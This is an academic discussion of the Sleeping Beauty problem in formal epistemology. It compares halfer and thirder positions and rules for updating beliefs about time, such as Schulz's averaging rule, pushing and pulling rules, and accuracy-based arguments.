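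A double halfer avoids this loss because her credence in heads is 1/2 both on Sunday and after she learns that it is Monday. Under Meacham's rule, which he calls compartmentalized conditionalization, she first settles her credences in whole worlds and then divides each world's share among the times still possible in it. When she learns that it is Monday, all of her 1/4 credence in tails-Tuesday moves to tails-Monday, whereas ordinary conditionalization would have split it between tails-Monday and heads-Monday. The view is appealing because she can agree with Lewis about her credence on waking and with Elga about her credence once she knows it is Monday. But she has to give up the second step of Schulz's rule, which treats evidence about the time like any other evidence.

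Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, shows how the Halfer Rule can go wrong. The rule sets the credence in any world that the evidence excludes to zero and scales up the credences in the remaining worlds, keeping their ratios. In Conitzer's example, the researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, again erasing her memory of Monday. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she can't tell the coins apart. When she wakes and sees heads, how confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

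On Sunday her credence in a match was 1/2, and seeing that one fair coin landed heads is surely no evidence about whether the other matches it. But her evidence excludes only the world with two tails, so the Halfer Rule gives 1/3 each to heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads. Only the first is a match, so her credence in a match falls to 1/3. By symmetry, it would also have fallen to 1/3 if she had seen tails, so she knows on Sunday that it will fall whatever she sees. If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, only heads-heads and heads-tails remain, and her credence goes back up to 1/2, as it would if they told her that it was Tuesday. Her credence could therefore be 1/3 while she is certain that it is about to rise to 1/2, with no sleep or memory loss in between.

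Schulz's rule avoids all this. Her Sunday credence in a match was 1/2 given that the first coin landed heads, and also 1/2 given that the second did. Any average of the two is 1/2, so she doesn't need to decide how likely it is to be Monday.

The example refutes the Halfer Rule, and with it Meacham's version of the double-halfer position, but not every halfer position. Conitzer considers a halfer who treats her present waking as a random draw from all her actual wakings. She is then certain to see heads in the heads-heads world and has a 1/2 probability of seeing heads in each mixed world, so her credence in a match is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2, which is the correct answer. But suppose the researchers wake her only on days when that day's coin landed heads. She now sees heads at every waking, and the same method gives 1/3. Her credence on seeing heads thus depends on whether they would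 have woken her to see tails. Schulz's rule gives 1/2 in both versions. In a case of John Pittard's, the random-draw method also gives different credences to two people who share all their information.

**Hawley argues that Beauty should be certain that it is Monday.** Of the halfer positions, only this one accepts Schulz's equation. Hawley starts from a principle he calls inertia: if a person's faculties stay in order and she neither gains nor loses relevant evidence, her credence should stay the same. On Monday morning Beauty's memory is still intact, so her credence in heads should still be 1/2. Hawley also accepts that it should be 1/2 given Monday. Together these imply that her credence in Monday should be 1. Schulz instead takes it as obvious that she is unsure of the day, and concludes that her credence in heads is below 1/2.

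Schulz acknowledges that it sounds odd for Beauty to be certain that it is Monday, and he compares doubting it with skepticism about dreams. A vivid dream might be indistinguishable from waking life, yet you are rationally certain that you are awake. On Monday, Beauty has fresh memories of Sunday, which are excellent evidence that Sunday was yesterday. If she is always certain that it is Monday, she will be right on Monday and wrong only if she is woken on Tuesday, which may not happen.

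Hawley imagines a poster on Beauty's door to show that waking teaches her nothing. She sees the poster on Sunday. If the coin lands heads, someone takes it down for all of Tuesday, and otherwise it stays up. Hawley supposes that she remains certain that the poster is on the door. That certainty alone would rule out heads-Tuesday, before she took account of being awake. On Schulz's rule, however, her Sunday certainty becomes a certainty that the poster was on the door on Sunday. Before waking, she can be sure that it is there *now* only if she is already sure that it isn't Tuesday after heads. The poster therefore supports Hawley's argument only if a belief about the present can stay unchanged as time passes, and the case of the man who was certain that it was Thursday shows that it can't.

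Spohn grants part of Hawley's case. Beauty's doubt about the day does not come from a poor sense of time, and if she took her memory at face value, she would conclude that no one has woken her since Sunday. But she knew on Sunday that the drug would leave her with the same apparent memories on Tuesday, so she can't treat having no memory of an earlier waking as a sign that it is Monday. Hawley answers that the dream skeptic could say the same about waking experience. The two cases are less alike than he suggests, because the skeptic offers only the possibility of a deceptive dream, while people Beauty trusts have told her that a fair coin decides whether there will be a day on which her memory misleads her. If a doctor told you that a coin toss would decide whether you spent tomorrow in a dream just like waking life, it would be rash to be certain tomorrow that you were awake.

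## Objections to updating by estimated elapsed time

Few published responses to *The Dynamics of Indexical Belief* discuss Schulz's rule by name. Spohn endorses its result and supplies the credence that it is Monday, which Schulz left open. Most of the criticism concerns a wider family of rules that carry old beliefs forward by however much time seems to have passed.

Jäger (2021) criticizes Schulz by name in *Immortal Beauty*, which argues that thirders are committed to a surprising view about reincarnation. On this view, if God tossed a coin to decide whether to give you one life or infinitely many, and told you so, you should be certain that you will have infinitely many. One step in the argument is a case in which Beauty does not exist on Sunday. Scientists create her as an adult and wake her once if the coin lands heads, or on both days, with the usual memory loss, if it lands tails.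 She has no Sunday credence in heads, so Schulz's rule yields no answer. Jäger calls this a defect because there must be some rational limits on what she may believe.

Schulz's rule does not determine what credences a person should have if they had none before, but neither does ordinary conditionalization. Both are rules for revising credences, and such a person needs a separate theory of where to start. Jäger's case does not show that Schulz's rule goes wrong for someone who remembers their earlier credences, as Beauty remembers hers from Sunday.

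### The coma case

A more serious objection comes from Schwarz's 2016 blog post *Belief update*, which distinguishes "pulling" from "pushing" rules. Under a pulling rule, a person estimates at the later time how long ago she held her old credences, shifts them by that amount, and then conditionalizes on her evidence. Under a pushing rule, she moves each possibility forward to whatever her next epistemic state would be if that possibility were actual. The post does not mention Schulz, but Schulz's rule is a pulling rule if it has the form that Spohn reports.

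Schwarz argues that pulling rules are wrong. Suppose doctors are about to put you into a coma. You are 90% confident that they will wake you after a week and 10% confident that they will wake you after a day. You also know that you will wake up feeling that only a day or two has passed, however long you slept. When you wake with that feeling, you should ignore it and still be 90% confident that you slept for a week.

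Suppose your sense of time, when you wake, gives a probability of 0.9 to one day having passed, 0.05 to two days and 0.01 to a week. A pulling rule multiplies these figures by your earlier credences:

- The coma lasted a day, and a day has passed: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- The coma lasted a week, and a week has passed: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

Most of your credence in a week's coma is assigned to times when you would still be unconscious, so finding that you have just woken eliminates that portion. Your credence that you slept for only a day is now 0.09 / 0.099, or about 0.91. You have become confident of the less likely outcome because of a feeling you knew would mislead you.

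Shifting by a considered estimate instead of a raw feeling, as a defender of pulling might propose, counts your earlier opinion twice. If your considered estimate is 0.9 for a week and 0.1 for a day, the two products are 0.81 and 0.01, and your credence in a week rises to about 0.99. The rule gives the correct answer, 0.9, only if the shift assigns a day and a week equal probability.

There is good reason to treat them that way, because a feeling you would have in either case is no evidence for one over the other. Spohn does much the same for Beauty, who has no hunch about how long she has slept. But he also holds that the only rational constraint on a person's sense of elapsed time is that time can't run backward. The coma case shows that this constraint is too weak.

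The case doesn't refute Schulz's averaging formula. Before the coma, your credence that it would last a week was 1 given that you would wake in seven days and 0 given that you would wake in one. The formula therefore requires only that your new credence in a week's coma equal your new credence that a week has passed. Both could be 0.9 or both 0.09. The case does show how much the formula leaves out, since the formula doesn't require you to keep your earlier, definite opinion about how long you would sleep.

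Schwarz suspects that pulling is popular because people treat their earlier self like an expert whose opinions they have been given. If an expert believes it is raining, you have to know where the expert is before you can tell whether it is raining near you. But you start from your own previous credences, and you don't need separate evidence about how they relate to you. This looks like a problem for Kim's defense of his shifting rule, because that defense relies on a principle about deferring to experts.

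### Pushing rules and perfect timekeeping

A pushing rule handles the coma case easily. Your next epistemic state comes when you wake, so your 0.9 credence that the coma will last a week becomes 0.9 credence that a week has passed, and the other 0.1 goes to a day having passed. You expected to wake with the same feeling of elapsed time in both cases, so neither waking nor the feeling changes these credences. Schwarz treats the sense of time like any other sense, as a source of evidence to conditionalize on.

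Pushing and pulling give different results in Beauty's case. If a pulling rule puts any credence on heads-Tuesday, it lowers her credence in heads, because being awake rules out heads-Tuesday. A pushing rule puts no credence there, because on Sunday Beauty's next epistemic state is the Monday waking, however the coin lands. Half her credence moves to heads-Monday and half to tails-Monday, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2 and she is certain that it is Monday. Schwarz calls this position steadfast halfing, and Hawley also defends it. The position satisfies Schulz's equation, so the disagreement is only over whether she should have any doubt that it is Monday.

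Suppose you are certain that it is noon when someone puts you in a sensory deprivation tank, where you can't tell how fast time is passing. If the rule always shifts your credences by five minutes, you must be certain at 12:05 that it is 12:05. Titelbaum calls this sort of certainty "crazy" in a comment on Schwarz's *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty*, a 2008 post that proposed an early version of the pushing rule. A rational person doesn't have to be a perfect timekeeper. Schulz's averaging rule and Spohn's shift avoid this objection because they allow a person to be unsure how much time has passed.

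Schwarz's rule shifts to the next point at which new information arrives, rather than by a fixed number of minutes. Titelbaum said he did not really understand this idea. It helps in some cases. If you are unsure at noon whether your next information will arrive in four minutes or in six, you will be just as unsure of the time when it arrives. But a person who is certain that each of her epistemic states comes one second after the last would have to keep perfect count for as long as she stayed in the tank. Under this rule, she can't lose track of time in a way that she didn't foresee. Schulz's rule is therefore better than Schwarz's for the tank but worse for the coma.

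Titelbaum's other objection to shifting rules, the case of Rip's long sleep, is less troubling, and Spohn's reply to it seems sufficient. Titelbaum's own rule avoids estimates of elapsed time. A person following it looks for a description that she is certain picks out the present moment, and then asks what she used to believe about the moment that fits that description.

Schwarz illustrates this with a barking dog. Suppose a dog will bark on just one of the two mornings, each equally likely. Beauty wakes and hears it, so she can describe the present as "the morning when I wake to barking". On Sunday she was certain there would be such a morning if the coin landed tails, but gave it a probability of 1/2 if the coin landed heads. Her new credence in heads is therefore (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

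Schwarz objects that Titelbaum's rule gives no answer when the wakings are exactly alike, because no suitable description is then available. The rule can also raise your confidence in strange theories. Suppose a theory says that you will live forever and have every humanly possible experience exactly once. If the theory is true, whatever you experience tomorrow was bound to happen to you at some time, so Titelbaum's rule makes you more confident of the theory with every new experience. Schulz's rule avoids this because it uses the probability that you would have the experience after a particular interval, and the theory need not make any experience more likely tomorrow.

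### One state with two successors

A drawback of steadfast halfing is that if the coin lands tails, Beauty will also be certain on Tuesday that it is Monday. Schwarz (2025) therefore changes the model in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*. If the coin lands tails, the drug makes Beauty wake on Tuesday in the same state as on Monday, so she will adopt the same credences on both days. Schwarz represents this by giving the Sunday state two successors after tails, Monday and Tuesday, and only one after heads.

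Schwarz then asks which waking credences Beauty should expect, on Sunday, to be most accurate. An accuracy measure scores credences by how close they come to the truth. Schwarz uses measures on which anyone with coherent credences expects them to score better than any alternative. The heads waking is weighted by Beauty's Sunday credence in heads, 1/2. If the two tails wakings share the other 1/2, they get 1/4 each, and the best credences are those of a Lewisian halfer. If each tails waking instead gets the full 1/2, all three wakings count equally and the best credence in heads is 1/3.

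Schwarz defends sharing the weight with the example of Fred, who lives on a planet called Sunday with two moons, Monday and Tuesday. Tonight a machine will destroy Fred's body and rebuild it on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine will also build a second copy on Tuesday. Giving each copy full weight would raise Fred's credence in tails to 2/3, and he could predict this before going to sleep. Full weighting would also make someone who was unsure whether the universe constantly splits people into copies, as on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, increasingly confident that it does, without any relevant evidence.

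This is a strong objection to full weights in cases of copying, but Beauty's case may be different. Schwarz notes that after heads there is no Fred on Tuesday, whereas Beauty still exists and is asleep. He thinks Fred's evidence on waking arguably supports heads to degree 1/2, and Beauty's only to degree 1/3.

Another possible objection is that the risk of memory loss shouldn't matter if the coin lands heads. In Schwarz's version, nobody then interferes with Beauty's memory, so she could follow the original pushing rule without error. Schwarz replies that what is rational for her can't depend on the result of a coin toss she hasn't seen. If it could, she ought to wake up certain of heads whenever the coin had landed heads.

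Ackermans shows that Schwarz's averaging method gives different answers depending on when the researchers erase Beauty's memory. Published versions of the problem differ on this timing.

| When Beauty loses her memory | Version | Heads on waking |
|---|---|---|
| After Monday, but only if tails | Schwarz | 1/2 |
| After Monday, however the coin lands | Lewis | 1/3 |
| After every waking | Elga | 3/7 |

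In Lewis's version, if the coin lands heads, Beauty wakes on Wednesday with no memories since Sunday. Wednesday therefore also counts as a direct successor of Sunday, so the weight on heads is split equally between Monday and Wednesday, and heads-Monday gets 1/4, the same as each tails waking. In Elga's version, tails also has a Wednesday successor, so each tails waking gets only 1/6, and the credence in heads is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 3/7.

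What Beauty will remember on Wednesday shouldn't affect her credence in heads on Monday, when she knows that it isn't Wednesday. Ackermans gives a more extreme case in which the researchers wake her on a million days if the coin lands tails, and tell her the date at once on all but the first two days. Her evidence on Monday is the same as in the original problem, but Schwarz's method now makes her about 99.9998% confident of heads.

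Ackermans repairs the method by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, which gives 1/2 in all three versions. But if the goal is accuracy, she should presumably also care about the accuracy of her credences after the researchers tell her that it is Monday. When Ackermans gives these later credences the same weight as her waking ones and uses a common accuracy measure, the Brier score, the best waking credence in heads is about 0.42. The exact figure depends on the measure and the weights, so it is not a serious alternative to 1/2 or 1/3, but it shows that the accuracy argument for 1/2 depends on how far into the future Beauty considers the accuracy of her credences.

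### Beauty's dreams

Ackermans's main argument against Lewisian halfers uses Lewis's own premise that only new relevant evidence can change a credence. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream before dawn on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. She knows she is dreaming and can reason perfectly well, but can't tell which day it is. In Ackermans's version, the researchers erase her memory of Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails.

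While she dreams, she has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so her credence in heads should still be 1/2. She has to divide this between heads-Monday and heads-Tuesday, so her credence in heads-Monday, x, must be less than 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she rules out heads-Tuesday, and her credence in heads becomes x / (x + 1/2), which is also less than 1/2. If she thinks while dreaming that the two days are equally likely and that the day is independent of the coin, x is 1/4 and her credence in heads on waking is 1/3.

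The calculation has the same structure as Spohn's, but the dream gives Beauty actual credences just before she wakes. A steadfast halfer is unaffected, since she is certain even in the dream that it is Monday.

Bradley objects to arguments of this kind on the ground that Beauty can never learn that heads-Tuesday is true. On this view, a person has to conditionalize on E only if she would have learned that E was false, had it been false. Ackermans answers with an example. You know that it is June, but not which day. Someone tosses a fair coin, and if it lands heads, you will die within five seconds unless it is June 1. Five seconds later you are still alive. You could never have learned that you had died, but you should surely now be confident of tails. By conditionalization, your credence in heads is (1/60) / (1/60 + 1/2) = 1/31. The rule that would save the Lewisian halfer's position leaves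 your credence in heads at 1/2, all of it on the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is June 1.

A halfer can also reply that the original Beauty doesn't dream, but would then need to explain why dreaming matters. Having dreamed is no evidence about the coin, and a Beauty who didn't dream could still work out what she would have believed if she had. The halfer would have to say why she shouldn't adopt the credences those beliefs would have led to. This is hard to defend, though someone who thinks that how a person reached her beliefs can matter, as well as her evidence, might try.

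Ackermans concedes that the argument does not apply to Schwarz's version, where Beauty loses her memory only if the coin lands tails. If she were dreaming on Tuesday after heads, she would remember Monday. Since she doesn't remember it, she can rule out heads-Tuesday while still dreaming, and she rules out nothing more when she wakes.

Spohn also tells the story this way, which creates a small problem for him. He gives heads-Tuesday some credence just before Beauty wakes, but if she keeps her memories while asleep, having none since Sunday should already have ruled it out. His answer is still 1/3, though her credence in heads would fall before she woke. Schulz's equation is unaffected, because on Sunday her credence in heads was 1/2 given that she would wake the next day with no memories since Sunday, and 0 given that she would do so the day after that.

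### Whether earlier beliefs constrain later ones

Schwarz doubts that a dispute of more than twenty years arose because one side miscalculated. He agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3. In his view, most arguments for 1/3 rely on judgments about what her present evidence supports, while the standard argument for 1/2 starts from her credence on Sunday. The right answer therefore depends on whether rationality constrains how beliefs change over time or only requires them to fit a person's evidence at each moment. Schwarz thinks it does constrain how they change, and that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 even though her evidence supports 1/3.

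Schulz doesn't fit neatly on either side of this division, because his rule starts from Sunday's credences but leads to a credence below 1/2. Schwarz lists him with Titelbaum, Kim, Moss and Spohn among authors who have tried to derive the thirder answer from rules about belief change. Schwarz raises three objections to the group but doesn't say which applies to whom.

- The proposed rules do not maximize expected accuracy. This is a problem for Schulz only if averaging over the two tails wakings is right, and Ackermans has given good reasons to doubt Schwarz's version of it.
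- Some of the rules let old beliefs constrain new ones about eternal matters but have the person work out the time from scratch. Schulz's formula comes close to this, since it takes her credences about elapsed time from her present state, and the coma case shows why that can be a mistake.
- Some of the rules are compatible with both steadfast halfing and thirding, and their authors rule out steadfast halfing only by intuition. This is true of Schulz, who simply takes it as obvious that Beauty is unsure of the day.

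Betting arguments do not settle the matter either. Schwarz accepts that a bookmaker can exploit a Lewisian halfer, but he constructs a similar pair of bets against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins her $8 on heads and loses her $7 on tails. On waking, with a credence of 1/3 in heads, she accepts one that loses her $9 on heads and wins her $6 on tails. Together, the bets lose her $1 either way. To avoid revealing the day, the bookmaker offers the second bet at every waking. If the coin landed tails, the bet counts only if she accepts it both times, and it pays out only once. Accepting is worthwhile if she is at least 3/4 confident that, given tails, she also accepts at the other waking. But she could just as consistently expect to refuse, so she need not accept the second bet and incur the sure loss.

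A more radical objection is that no rule linking past and present beliefs can be a requirement of rationality. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz says that most philosophers seem to take this view, and he thinks this is why his own replacement for conditionalization has persuaded hardly anyone. On their view, a person's past beliefs matter only if they are part of her present evidence. Schwarz finds this implausible. If her evidence is only what she now perceives, she would have to give up most of her beliefs about her surroundings whenever she closed her eyes. His opponents must therefore mean something broader by "evidence", and he complains that they rarely explain what.

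If they are right, Schulz's rule is not a basic requirement on belief, but they can still accept what it implies for Beauty. Schwarz argues, without appealing to what she believed on Sunday, that her present evidence together with the fact that it is Monday supports heads to degree 1/2. To fit her evidence, her credence in heads should then be half her credence that it is Monday, whether or not she had earlier beliefs to update.
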